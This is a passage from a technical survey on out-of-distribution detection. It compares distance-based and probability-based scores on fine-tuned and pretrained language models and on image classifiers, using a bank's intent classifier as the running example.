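A pretrained language model such as RoBERTa computes useful features before it sees any labelled queries, because learning to fill in missing words in a large body of text tends to give texts on similar subjects similar features. The bank could apply a distance score to these features directly, using its own queries only to estimate the means and the covariance. Or it could fine-tune the model to predict the 77 intents and then score the changed features. In experiments with RoBERTa, fine-tuning usually helped to detect new classes from the same domain but made it harder to detect text from another domain or source.

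Pretraining also changes what "unfamiliar" means. RoBERTa has probably read many sentences about sport, so a question about sports teams is unfamiliar only compared with the bank's queries. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, therefore define ID by the task's dataset and ignore the pretraining text. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that web-scale training has made the boundary between ID and OOD less clear.

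### Fine-tuned transformers and the Mahalanobis score

In 2021 the evidence favoured fine-tuning. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues trained several encoders to classify intents with cross-entropy and compared detection scores on each (*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, 2021). The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa and for a convolutional network (CNN) that starts from fixed word vectors.

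| Encoder | Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | MSP | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| CNN | Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa | MSP | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on all three datasets with RoBERTa. With the CNN, it did worse than MSP on SNIPS, where results varied a lot between runs, and had a higher FPR95 on CLINC150 (27.8% against 24.4%). Both encoders were trained with the same loss, so the loss alone does not determine whether the features suit the score.

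On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, the average cosine between two class means was 0.00 for fine-tuned RoBERTa and 0.35 for the CNN, and RoBERTa's class means all had nearly the same length. This resembles the evenly spaced means of neural collapse. Podolskiy and colleagues also ranked the directions of feature space by how much the ID queries vary along them. Outliers stood out in the directions after the 150th in fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not in the CNN or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

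A detector can use this without fitting one Gaussian per class. Mahalanobis distance to a single mean of all queries worked about as well as distance to the nearest class mean, while Euclidean distance did far worse. Rescaling by the covariance therefore seems to have mattered more than assuming one cluster per intent.

### A loss that favours distance scores

The 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues that introduced the cosine score also varied the training loss. It fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on four datasets in turn, two of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), one of questions (TREC-10) and 20 Newsgroups, with outliers from other tasks. Besides cross-entropy alone, the paper tried adding SupCon or a new margin loss. For each example i, the margin loss adds up two averages:

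- ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² over the other members p of its class in the batch
- max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²) over the members n of other classes

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between two members of the same class in the batch. If ξ is 4, a member of another class at a squared distance of 3 adds 1 to the loss, and one at 9 adds nothing. The loss uses unscaled features, so it acts on distances, whereas SupCon compares only directions. The table shows average FPR95.

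| Score | Cross-entropy | With SupCon | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Cosine | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |

SupCon made every score worse on average. The margin loss removed 77% of the errors with Mahalanobis and 61% with cosine, but only 11% with energy and 4% with MSP. Mou and colleagues' full intent grid did not show this kind of interaction between loss and score. The distance scores gained most even though they had the least room to improve. Because cosine gained too, the gains can't be attributed specifically to the Gaussian assumption in Mahalanobis.

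The size of the effect is uncertain. About four fifths of the Mahalanobis gain came from SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later reported an FPR95 of 29.43% on SST-2 for the margin loss with Mahalanobis, using the smaller RoBERTa and a partly different set of outliers. Zhou and colleagues' own average FPR95 for the smaller model was 2.0% over four datasets, so their SST-2 figure cannot have been above 8%.

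The near-perfect results also disappeared when the outliers were new classes. Zhou and colleagues held out one class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups and trained on the rest, and none of the combinations they report reached an AUROC of 80%. The margin loss raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 75.5% to 76.6% on TREC-10 and from 77.2% to 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups. With MSP, it lowered AUROC on TREC-10 from 73.7% to 64.1%, so a loss that suits distance scores can apparently make class probabilities worse at detecting outliers.

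### New domains and new classes

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the model needed fine-tuning by comparing RoBERTa's original features with those after ten epochs of cross-entropy training. The table gives AUROC for three kinds of outlier.

| Training data and outliers | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | kNN, pretrained | kNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from another task (RTE) | 100.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% | 92.2% |
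| Long film reviews (IMDB); short ones (SST-2) | 99.6% | 89.3% | 96.7% | 86.5% |
| News items; items from other news categories | 55.0% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 92.4% |

When the training data was newsgroup posts, the pretrained features gave an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven outlier datasets. The same features did worst on new categories of news, where the Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing.

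The angles between features help explain the reversal. Before fine-tuning, the class means of the newsgroup posts were about 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own class mean. The classes therefore formed one small cluster. Text from another domain falls outside such a cluster, but a new category from the same news site falls inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the class means were about 91 degrees apart. New categories can then fall between the class clusters, but text from another domain also tends to fall there rather than far from all of them.

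Fine-tuning also made the choice of score matter less. On the news categories, kNN's lead over Mahalanobis fell from 26.6 points to 3.7 after fine-tuning. Training with ordinary cross-entropy evidently made these features much more suitable for the Gaussian-based Mahalanobis score. This result comes from a single run on one dataset.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early, which looks like good advice for the film reviews. Between the first and tenth epochs, accuracy went from 93.8% to 93.9%, while the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. On the news categories, stopping after one epoch would have lowered accuracy by 14.5 points and Mahalanobis AUROC by 5.8 points. The AUROC of kNN would have been no lower, because it was already 92.7% after one epoch.

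Freezing the encoder and training only a classification layer preserves the pretrained features, but the resulting models classified poorly. The best reached 61% accuracy on the newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A bank that wanted both good classification and the original features would have to keep two copies of the model.

### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of shift more systematically. Four of their tests kept the task's classes but changed the source of the text, for example from tweets to Wikipedia comments in toxic language detection. Four others held out some of a dataset's classes. The table gives average FPR95 for the smaller RoBERTa.

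| Score | Features | Same classes, new source | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Pretrained | 29.90% | 70.68% |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 80.95% | 33.89% |
| kNN | Pretrained | 28.67% | 63.92% |
| kNN | Fine-tuned | 80.99% | 32.84% |
| MSP | Fine-tuned | 88.94% | 56.89% |

Switching between Mahalanobis and kNN changed FPR95 by less than 7 points, while fine-tuning changed it by 31 to 52 points. For a bank, deciding whether to fine-tune would therefore matter more than choosing between these two scores.

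The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning discards information irrelevant to the labels. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone nearly separates them. But length does not make a review positive or negative, so a classifier can discard it without increasing its loss. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on RoBERTa's features at different stages of fine-tuning, some to predict sentence length and others to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The accuracy of these small classifiers fell as fine-tuning on SST-2 went on, and so did the AUROC for IMDB outliers.

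Two quantities can fall together without one causing the other, so a further experiment helps test the explanation. Training the classification layer first and then the whole model is meant to distort the pretrained features less. It cut FPR95 on new sources from 80.95% to 60.26% but raised it from 33.89% to 41.59% on new classes. The improvement on new sources supports the explanation, though most of the damage remained. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports a loosely similar result in detecting AI-written text. On text from generators absent from training, a simple classifier on frozen features scored 0.893 with about 25 labelled examples per class, while a fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831. That task has labels for both kinds of text, so it concerns generalisation more than outlier detection.

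Whether losing this information matters to the user depends on what the detector should reject. If a customer reports a lost card in slang, the bank would normally still want to help. Zhou and colleagues do not count such inputs as outliers, but Chen and colleagues do, arguing that accuracy tends to fall on them and that a cautious system should refuse them when mistakes have serious consequences.

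For users who want to detect both new sources and new classes, Chen and colleagues propose GNOME. It computes a Mahalanobis score on the pretrained features and another on the fine-tuned ones, standardises each with its mean and standard deviation on ID validation data, and averages the two. FPR95 was 36.88% on new sources and 36.10% on new classes. In each case, this was slightly worse than the better of the two single models and far better than the other. Over all eight tests, GNOME averaged 36.50%, compared with 55.35% for an ensemble of five fine-tuned models, so the gain does not come merely from using more than one model.

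The pretrained model did poorly on new classes partly because of how the detector extracted features. RoBERTa computes a vector for every token, but the main experiments used only the vector for the start-of-text marker. Averaging over all tokens in the first and last layers cut the pretrained Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on new classes from 70.68% to 47.54%, but raised it on new sources from 29.90% to 36.00%.

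Other layers can also help after fine-tuning. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, trained BERT with SupCon on a vector assembled from all twelve layers. With half of the CLINC150 intents hidden, FPR95 fell from 38.97% for their baseline to 26.59% with cosine, and from 39.33% to 28.03% with Mahalanobis. The two scores again gave similar results. The method also alters the training queries and penalises overlap between neighbouring layers, so the improvement may not come entirely from using the middle layers.

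### Which scores suit decoder models?

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once, but most large language models are decoders, trained to predict the next token. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the features of the last token and, for MSP and energy, the model's output for the first token of each class name. They fine-tuned the models to generate the class name as text, training only small added matrices and keeping the original weights fixed.

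The table gives AUROC with half of CLINC150's banking intents as the known classes and the other half as outliers.

| Score | 7B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned | 65B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 89.1% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.6% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| MSP | 72.0% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Energy | 72.2% | 93.0% | 82.6% |

Both distance scores did much better than MSP and energy on the frozen models. Fine-tuning improved all four scores, and this time it did not noticeably harm detection of other tasks. With SST-2 as the training data, both distance scores stayed above 99% AUROC. But these outliers had different topics and tasks, so the test did not include the changes of source on which fine-tuned RoBERTa failed. The form of fine-tuning may also matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced the text output with an ordinary classification layer on SST-2, all the scores got worse, especially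 the distance scores.

Cosine needed far less data than Mahalanobis. With one example per banking intent, cosine reached 90.5%, while Mahalanobis scored exactly 50%. A single example equals its own class mean, so every deviation is zero and there is no covariance to estimate. With five examples per intent, cosine reached 96.2% and Mahalanobis 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues attribute cosine's success to isotropy, meaning that features point evenly in all directions. Earlier work had found that the features of BERT-like models lie in a narrow cone. The average cosine between pairs of CLINC150 queries was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B. Isotropic features would give an average near 0, so LLaMA's features still share a strong common direction, although their cone is wider than RoBERTa's.

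A narrow cone need not ruin detection either, since only the order of the distances matters. Frozen RoBERTa-large reached 99.8% with cosine when the training data were newsgroup posts. On SST-2 it reached only 91.9% with cosine, against 97.1% with Mahalanobis, which subtracts the class mean and so removes the common direction. That gap fits part of Liu and colleagues' account, but their comparison of fine-tuned models fits it less well. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 79.3% with cosine on the banking intents, far below LLaMA-7B's 96.4%. Yet Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves RoBERTa's class means almost at right angles, so the narrow cone should already be gone.

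Papers from 2026 still disagree about geometry. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) assumes that transformer language models keep familiar inputs in a narrow cone and hypothesizes that OOD queries fall outside it. *AP-OOD* (2026) identifies a problem in an earlier step, when token features are averaged. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens with features 1 and −1, and an outlier has two tokens with feature 0. Both average to 0, so no distance between averages can separate them. The paper replaces plain averaging with attention pooling. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fits a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar examples, to the hidden states of recent models and compares layers.

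Likelihood is another natural score for a decoder, because next-token training raises the probability of the training text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses likelihood-based scores from fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models. Chen and colleagues had tried a simple version with the much smaller GPT-2, fine-tuned on in-distribution text. The objective and the score matched closely, but FPR95 was still 93.42% on new classes and 65.81% on new sources. A request for an unsupported banking service can be as predictable, word by word, as a request for a supported one.

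### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A bank using a large model today might write a prompt and train nothing. The question is then whether the score matches the prompt, rather than a training objective. Liu and colleagues' experiments with frozen models come closest to this case. The researchers placed each query in a short template that marked where the input ended and the output began, but the template did not include a list of intents or an instruction to name one.

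MSP and energy treat the model's next token as a choice among the class names, but this template often gave a frozen model no cue to produce a class name. On SST-2, energy on LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 36.8%, so it ranked outliers as more familiar than film reviews more often than not. Fine-tuning raised MSP by 21.6 points on the banking intents and cosine by only 7.3, which suggests that much of MSP's poor performance before fine-tuning came from the output not being tied to the classes.

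A prompt that lists all 77 intents might supply that link without any training, and could also offer "none of these" as an answer. Liu and colleagues did not try one, so their results may understate how well MSP works on a carefully prompted model. The distance scores don't require the model to name a class, but they depend on the prompt because the last token is part of the template and its features change with the wording. If the bank rewrites its prompt, it will have to recompute the reference features and the threshold.

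## When does the mismatch hurt, and can that be known before outliers appear?

In the experiments so far, the best score has changed with the network, its training and the outliers. A bank about to launch its assistant has the network and the training queries, but not the foreign requests that customers will send, so it cannot test which score works best. Two large studies of image classifiers are relevant here. One measures how much the choice of score depends on the training recipe, and the other tries to choose scores from measurements of the features.

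### How much depends on the pairing

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, using eight outlier datasets. The networks were all ResNet-50s and differed only in their training. Some recipes used heavy image augmentation, some used adversarially altered images, and some began with contrastive training and added a classification layer afterwards.

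No detector was best for every recipe. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank at 5.15 out of 21, so about four other detectors did better on a typical network.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC by source. The kind of outlier explained 34.2% of it, and the interaction between network and detector explained 21.1%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. This interaction measures how well particular networks and detectors fit together, an effect that hardly appeared in Mou and colleagues' twelve combinations.

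With 1,176 pairs, some interaction would appear by chance. The three-way interaction, which also involves the kind of outlier, has three times as many free terms and explained 8.7%. Even if that 8.7% were all noise, chance would account for only about 2.9 of the 21.1 points.

This is partly because recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits. That hurts detectors that rely on particular feature values, such as ReAct, which cuts off unusually large features. ReAct, like SCALE, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 recipe, probably because researchers had developed it on networks of that kind. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training images, lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed.

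The bank can always measure accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network detects outliers. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), and then fell very slightly (−0.08). So among networks that already classify reasonably well, a more accurate one is not necessarily better at detection.

Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on validation data that included some outliers, so these results do not show how well the detectors would work if no outliers were available for tuning.

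### Which scores lead on which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network, the training method and the set of labels. They compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which merges the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20. Some of the VGG-13 networks were trained with plain cross-entropy. Others were also trained to output a confidence estimate, or had an extra "abstain" class.

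They ran 22 scores on these networks, though not kNN, and used a series of rank tests to find the leaders:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of conditions, such as the training set and the outlier dataset.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Compare the scores in pairs, and group those that the tests cannot tell apart.
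4. Report the group that contains the best average rank.

The leading group had 2.5 members on average. Reporting a group avoids naming a single winner when the differences are small. But comparing 22 scores in pairs takes 231 tests, and the main analysis does not correct for that number. Some scores may therefore have missed the leading group by chance. With a correction, the leading groups kept all their members and some gained new ones.

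| Outliers | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, sometimes NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Most of these scores are new here:

- CTM is the highest cosine between the features and any class's weight vector.
- fDBD is the average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by the distance from the mean training feature.
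- NNGuide multiplies the negative energy by the similarity to nearby training examples, giving more weight to those with low energy.
- Residual and reconstruction scores measure how far the features lie outside the directions in which training features vary most. The kernel version allows curved surfaces, and ViM combines the residual with energy.
- pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the network also learned from the test input, under each possible label.

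The Mahalanobis score rarely led on either network. Scaling the features to length 1 improved it in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but usually not enough to reach the leading group. In a separate test on ImageNet networks, the scaled version was the single best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the unscaled version was best in 6%. Results for the Mahalanobis score on small images therefore don't hold for large ones.

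Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change from near to far outliers on VGG-13 to feature length, because long features can make a far outlier's energy and maximum logit resemble those of familiar data. CTM doesn't depend on length, and fDBD largely cancels it. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete, because the NNGuide score also grows with feature length and still performs best on far outliers.

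The comparison also leaves out ID images that the network misclassifies, which favours scores based on class probabilities. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP separated outliers from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified images with an AUROC of 67.7%. For kNN, the AUROCs were 89.1% and 84.0%.

### Measuring the features

To explain these differences, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how close each network was to neural collapse, in which classes shrink to evenly spaced points. Their eight measurements, taken from the training data, are all lower when collapse is stronger. Six describe how equal in length and how evenly and widely spaced the class means are, and likewise the classifier's weight vectors. A seventh compares the variation within classes to the variation between them.

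The eighth, called self-duality, measures whether the weights line up with the class means. If M is the matrix of centred class means and W the matrix of weights, both arranged with one column per class, it is

‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖²

This measure is 0 when the weights are proportional to the means and 2 when the two are unrelated. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT. A score such as CTM, which represents each class by its weight vector, therefore suits the VGG-13 networks much better. In the ViT, the feature vector of a typical ID image may not point in the direction of its class's weights.

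The within-class measurement is harder to interpret. For K classes, it is usually the trace of S times the pseudoinverse of the between-class covariance, divided by K. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide by K a second time, so the VGG-13 values in the table are multiplied by K to undo this.

| Training data | Classes | As reported | Usual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.08 |
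| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.0095 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0079 | 0.79 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.0021 | 0.42 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that the TinyImageNet networks have by far the tightest classes, and they use this to explain why CTM does best there. Under the usual version of the within-class measurement, CIFAR-10 has the tightest classes and TinyImageNet is second to last. Their explanation may still be right, because TinyImageNet also has good self-duality, but it can't be based on the within-class measurement.

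### Do similar networks favour the same scores?

If the geometry of the features determines which scores work, then the scores should rank in a similar order on two networks with similar measurements. A Mantel test checks this by computing two distances for every pair of networks, one between their sets of eight measurements and one between their score rankings, and correlating the two lists of distances. To judge significance, it repeatedly shuffles which ranking belongs to which network and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as it was before shuffling.

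The correlations were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the ViT (all p ≤ 0.002). This is good evidence that geometry and rankings are related, but a Mantel correlation compares distances between networks, so it doesn't identify which score to use.

The geometry also depends partly on the training set, which could itself determine the ranking. The measurement with the strongest correlation was usually how far the weight vectors fall short of the widest equal spacing. For VGG-13, its value was 0.25 with 10 classes, 0.14 with 20, and 0.07 with 100 and 200, so it is nearly a proxy for the number of classes. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for accuracy and the training set, the correlation remained significant in three of the four groups. Geometry therefore seems to add some information, though these tests cannot show that it causes the rankings.

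### Choosing scores for a new network

In a more practical test, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked whether the eight measurements can be used to pick good scores for a network that nobody has tested on outliers. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression on the VGG-13 networks to predict, from the eight measurements, the probability that the score belongs to the leading group. They then applied these regressions, unchanged, to ResNet-18 networks and shortlisted every score with a probability of at least 50%. This gave one shortlist per network, with about eight of the 22 scores on it.

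They judged the shortlists by regret, which is the error of the best score on the shortlist minus the error of the best score overall. If the best of all 22 scores has an error of 150 on some network and the best on the shortlist has 151, the regret is 1.

The error measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. At each threshold, it takes the share of all test inputs that are outliers the detector accepts, and then averages these shares as the detector goes from accepting nothing to accepting everything. When outliers make up a share π of the test set and every ID input is correctly classified,

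AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

On a fixed test set, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does. The reported AUGRC values appear to be in thousandths. If so, a difference of 2.5 in reported AUGRC corresponds to one percentage point of AUROC when the test set has equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers.

| Outliers | CTM on every network | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
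| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

CTM was the strongest score when the same one had to be used on every network. The predicted shortlists cut mean regret relative to CTM by 55% for near outliers, 75% for middle ones and 80% for far ones. Much of this improvement comes from trying about eight scores instead of one, since random shortlists of the same size achieve more than half of it. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted ones cut regret by 36% for near and middle outliers and 65% for far ones.

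The regret is also small in practical terms. With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, always using CTM gives a regret of about 0.8 to 1.4 points of AUROC. The predicted shortlist reduces this to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, but that figure assumes the user picks the best detection score on the list, and choosing it reliably requires outliers.

Building the predictor also required outliers, because the leading groups it learned from came from tests of VGG-13 on outlier datasets. The ResNet-18 test used the same training sets and outlier datasets, so only the networks were new. A bank could use the same approach only if someone had first tested many intent classifiers on foreign requests.

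The predictor didn't transfer well beyond related convolutional networks. Random shortlists did about as well on fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet models. The predictor failed for far outliers on classifiers built on self-supervised features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test text models or networks trained with supervised contrastive loss. Janiak and colleagues' rule for choosing how much feature length to keep also needs only ID data, but it improved little on a fixed choice.

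A bank might instead choose a score that seldom fails badly. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as kNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. Apart from a small check on transformers, their evidence comes from ResNet-50 image classifiers, so the recommendation is a reasonable starting point for intent classifiers but hasn't been tested on them.

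### Filtering the features

Another way to reduce mismatch without outliers is to remove feature directions that carry little of the training variation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find the main directions of variation with principal component analysis (PCA). If P is the matrix of the directions they keep and μ the mean training feature, the filtered features are

ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ

They then compute the score from ĥ. One version uses the same directions for all inputs, and another uses directions fitted to the predicted class. They choose the number of directions using ID data.

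On VGG-13, the shared filter improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, by an average of 24.1 units of AUGRC. With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, that would be nearly 10 points of AUROC, far more than the regret from choosing one good score over another. The filter probably helps because it drops the nearly collapsed directions, where the inverse covariance magnifies tiny deviations. Even with the filter, the Mahalanobis score did not reach a leading group on these networks.

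On the ViT, by contrast, the class-specific filter, which uses the predicted class, gave the largest gains, mainly for reconstruction error and for GradNorm, a score based on the size of a gradient. The shared filter helped logit-based scores slightly, by 0.50 to 0.65 units. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuned ViTs retain variation from pretraining that a class-specific filter removes better than a shared one.

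Discarding low-variance directions can also remove the signal needed to detect outliers. In one ViT that Janiak and colleagues examined, these directions contributed most to detection. So a user can choose how many directions to keep without seeing any outliers, but may not be able to tell from ID data whether filtering will help.

### Do tighter clusters help?

Evidence is mixed on whether tightening classes helps Mahalanobis and other distance scores, even though these scores seem to need tight classes. Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, report that stronger collapse improves outlier detection but harms generalisation to other distributions. This resembles the trade-off with fine-tuned RoBERTa, where training removed information that was not needed to predict the labels.

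*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports the opposite effect on detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, which penalizes the squared distance between an example's features and a center for its class. Center loss raised classification accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but made detection worse on all three outlier datasets.

| Outliers | AUROC without center loss | AUROC with center loss |
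|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9372 | 0.9163 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | 0.9079 | 0.8955 |
| Random noise | 1.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Average | 0.9483 | 0.9366 |

The evidence for harm is weak. This is a single-author preprint, and the network without center loss was trained only once. The five runs with center loss had averages ranging from 0.9209 to 0.9448, a range twice as wide as the difference in the table. The run without center loss beat all five, so the effect may be real, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

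Ray combined the Mahalanobis distance with a cosine similarity and the entropy of the class probabilities, using a small network. This network was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and random noise, so the method falls outside the outlier-free setting. Leaving SVHN out of the training raised the average AUROC slightly, from 0.9366 to 0.9377, although the change is described in the text as a decline.

Ray suggests that center loss squeezes the space between classes or makes the covariance unstable. The first explanation fits poorly with his measurements, in which the ratio of the distance between classes to their width rose from 2.5 to 7.5.

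The second is more plausible. A related effect may come from the constant, 0.00001, that he adds to every variance to keep the covariance invertible. His features have length 1 and 512 dimensions. If training shrinks the total variance within classes to 0.005, the average variance per direction is also about 0.00001. The added constant is then as large as the average variance, and the score moves towards Euclidean distance. Center loss may therefore have changed the score as well as the features. Testing this would require varying both the constant and the strength of the center loss.

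Tighter classes improve a distance score only if the distances of in-distribution inputs shrink by a larger factor than those of outliers. Measurements of the training classes cannot show whether this happens.

### More classes, fewer examples per class

The number of classes affects class probabilities. Suppose a network has 100 classes, two of which are similar dog breeds. For a photograph of one breed, the logits for both breeds are 10 and the others are 0. For an outlier, one logit is 6 and the others are 0. MSP is 0.50 for the dog and 0.80 for the outlier, so it ranks the outlier as more familiar. The maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 6 for the outlier, so it ranks them correctly.

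A larger set of labels usually contains more pairs like this. As expected, earlier work that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite found that MSP and the maximum logit often do about equally well on CIFAR-10, but the maximum logit can be much better on ImageNet, which has more labels. This is a reason to be wary of MSP for a bank with 77 closely related intents.

CIFAR-100 and SuperCIFAR-100 allow a closer comparison because they contain the same images. On VGG-13, fDBD did best with the 100 original classes, while energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide did best after the classes were merged into 20. Merging also made each class more varied and raised the number of images per class from 500 to 2,500, so the change can't be attributed to the number of classes alone. Genç and colleagues' comparison of training losses has a similar problem, because the datasets on which cross-entropy did better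 differ from CIFAR-10 in more than the number of classes.

When all classes share one covariance, the gap that Maciejewski and colleagues simulated between the Mahalanobis scores of training and new inputs depends on the total number of training examples. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distances of new ID inputs are about 1/(1 − d/n) times those of the training examples, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. With RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, the squared distances of new inputs are about 8% larger for 10,000 training queries and about twice as large for 1,500.

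The bank can check this before any outliers appear by comparing its training queries with held-out queries. If the gap is much larger than the formula predicts, stronger collapse on the training queries may be part of the cause. Fitting the means and covariance on held-out queries would avoid that problem, if there are enough of them.

The accuracy of a class mean depends on the number of examples in the class. Even if the covariance is known exactly, estimating the mean from m examples raises the expected squared distance of new queries in that class from d to d(1 + 1/m). In 768 dimensions, the expected squared distance is 776 for an intent with 100 examples and 845 for one with 10. A threshold that accepts 95% of queries from the common intents would be about 841, so it would reject roughly half of the legitimate queries for the rare intent. Dividing each class's squared distance by 1 +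 1/m corrects this and requires only the training counts.

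## Can a detector fail even when objective and score match?

A detector can fail even when objective and score match, because it can use only what the encoder keeps and must decide what counts as unusual without having seen an outlier. Both problems remain even when the features follow the assumed distribution exactly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. The conference version has a narrower title, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*.

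Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classification is among known classes, while scores based on features measure how far an input lies from the training features. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. If Li and colleagues are right, fitting the features to the score only gives a better measurement of uncertainty or distance, so the detector can still fail.

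### Features that hold no signal

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the outliers. The network classified 95% of ID test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Along the two main directions of variation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the training loss did not reward one.

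The bank's encoder could ignore nouns for the same reason. If the word "freeze" is enough to pick the right intent, an unsupported request to freeze a mortgage payment may get nearly the same features as a request to freeze a card.

If a supported query and an outlier have the same features h, any score s(h) is the same for both. If outlier features have the same distribution as ID features, the AUROC of any score is 50%, counting ties as half. This holds even if every class is perfectly Gaussian with a shared covariance.

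Partial overlap between outliers and ID inputs also limits detection. Suppose the share of outliers that fall in any region of feature space is at most 20 percentage points higher than the share of ID inputs that fall there. A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs can then catch at most 25% of the outliers.

AUROC can hide this limit. If dogs had exactly the same features as cats, and the three known classes (cats, airplanes and trucks) were equally common, a score designed with knowledge of the dogs could rank all cats and dogs as more unusual than airplanes and trucks. Its AUROC would be 83%, because dogs would outrank two thirds of the ID images and tie with the rest. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would still accept at least 85% of the cats, and therefore at least 85% of the dogs.

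To estimate how much information real networks keep, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called the Oracle, on the features of both ID images and outliers. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no feature-based score can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000, the gap was still over 5 points for the largest network they tested, a ViT-G/14 pretrained with DINOv2.

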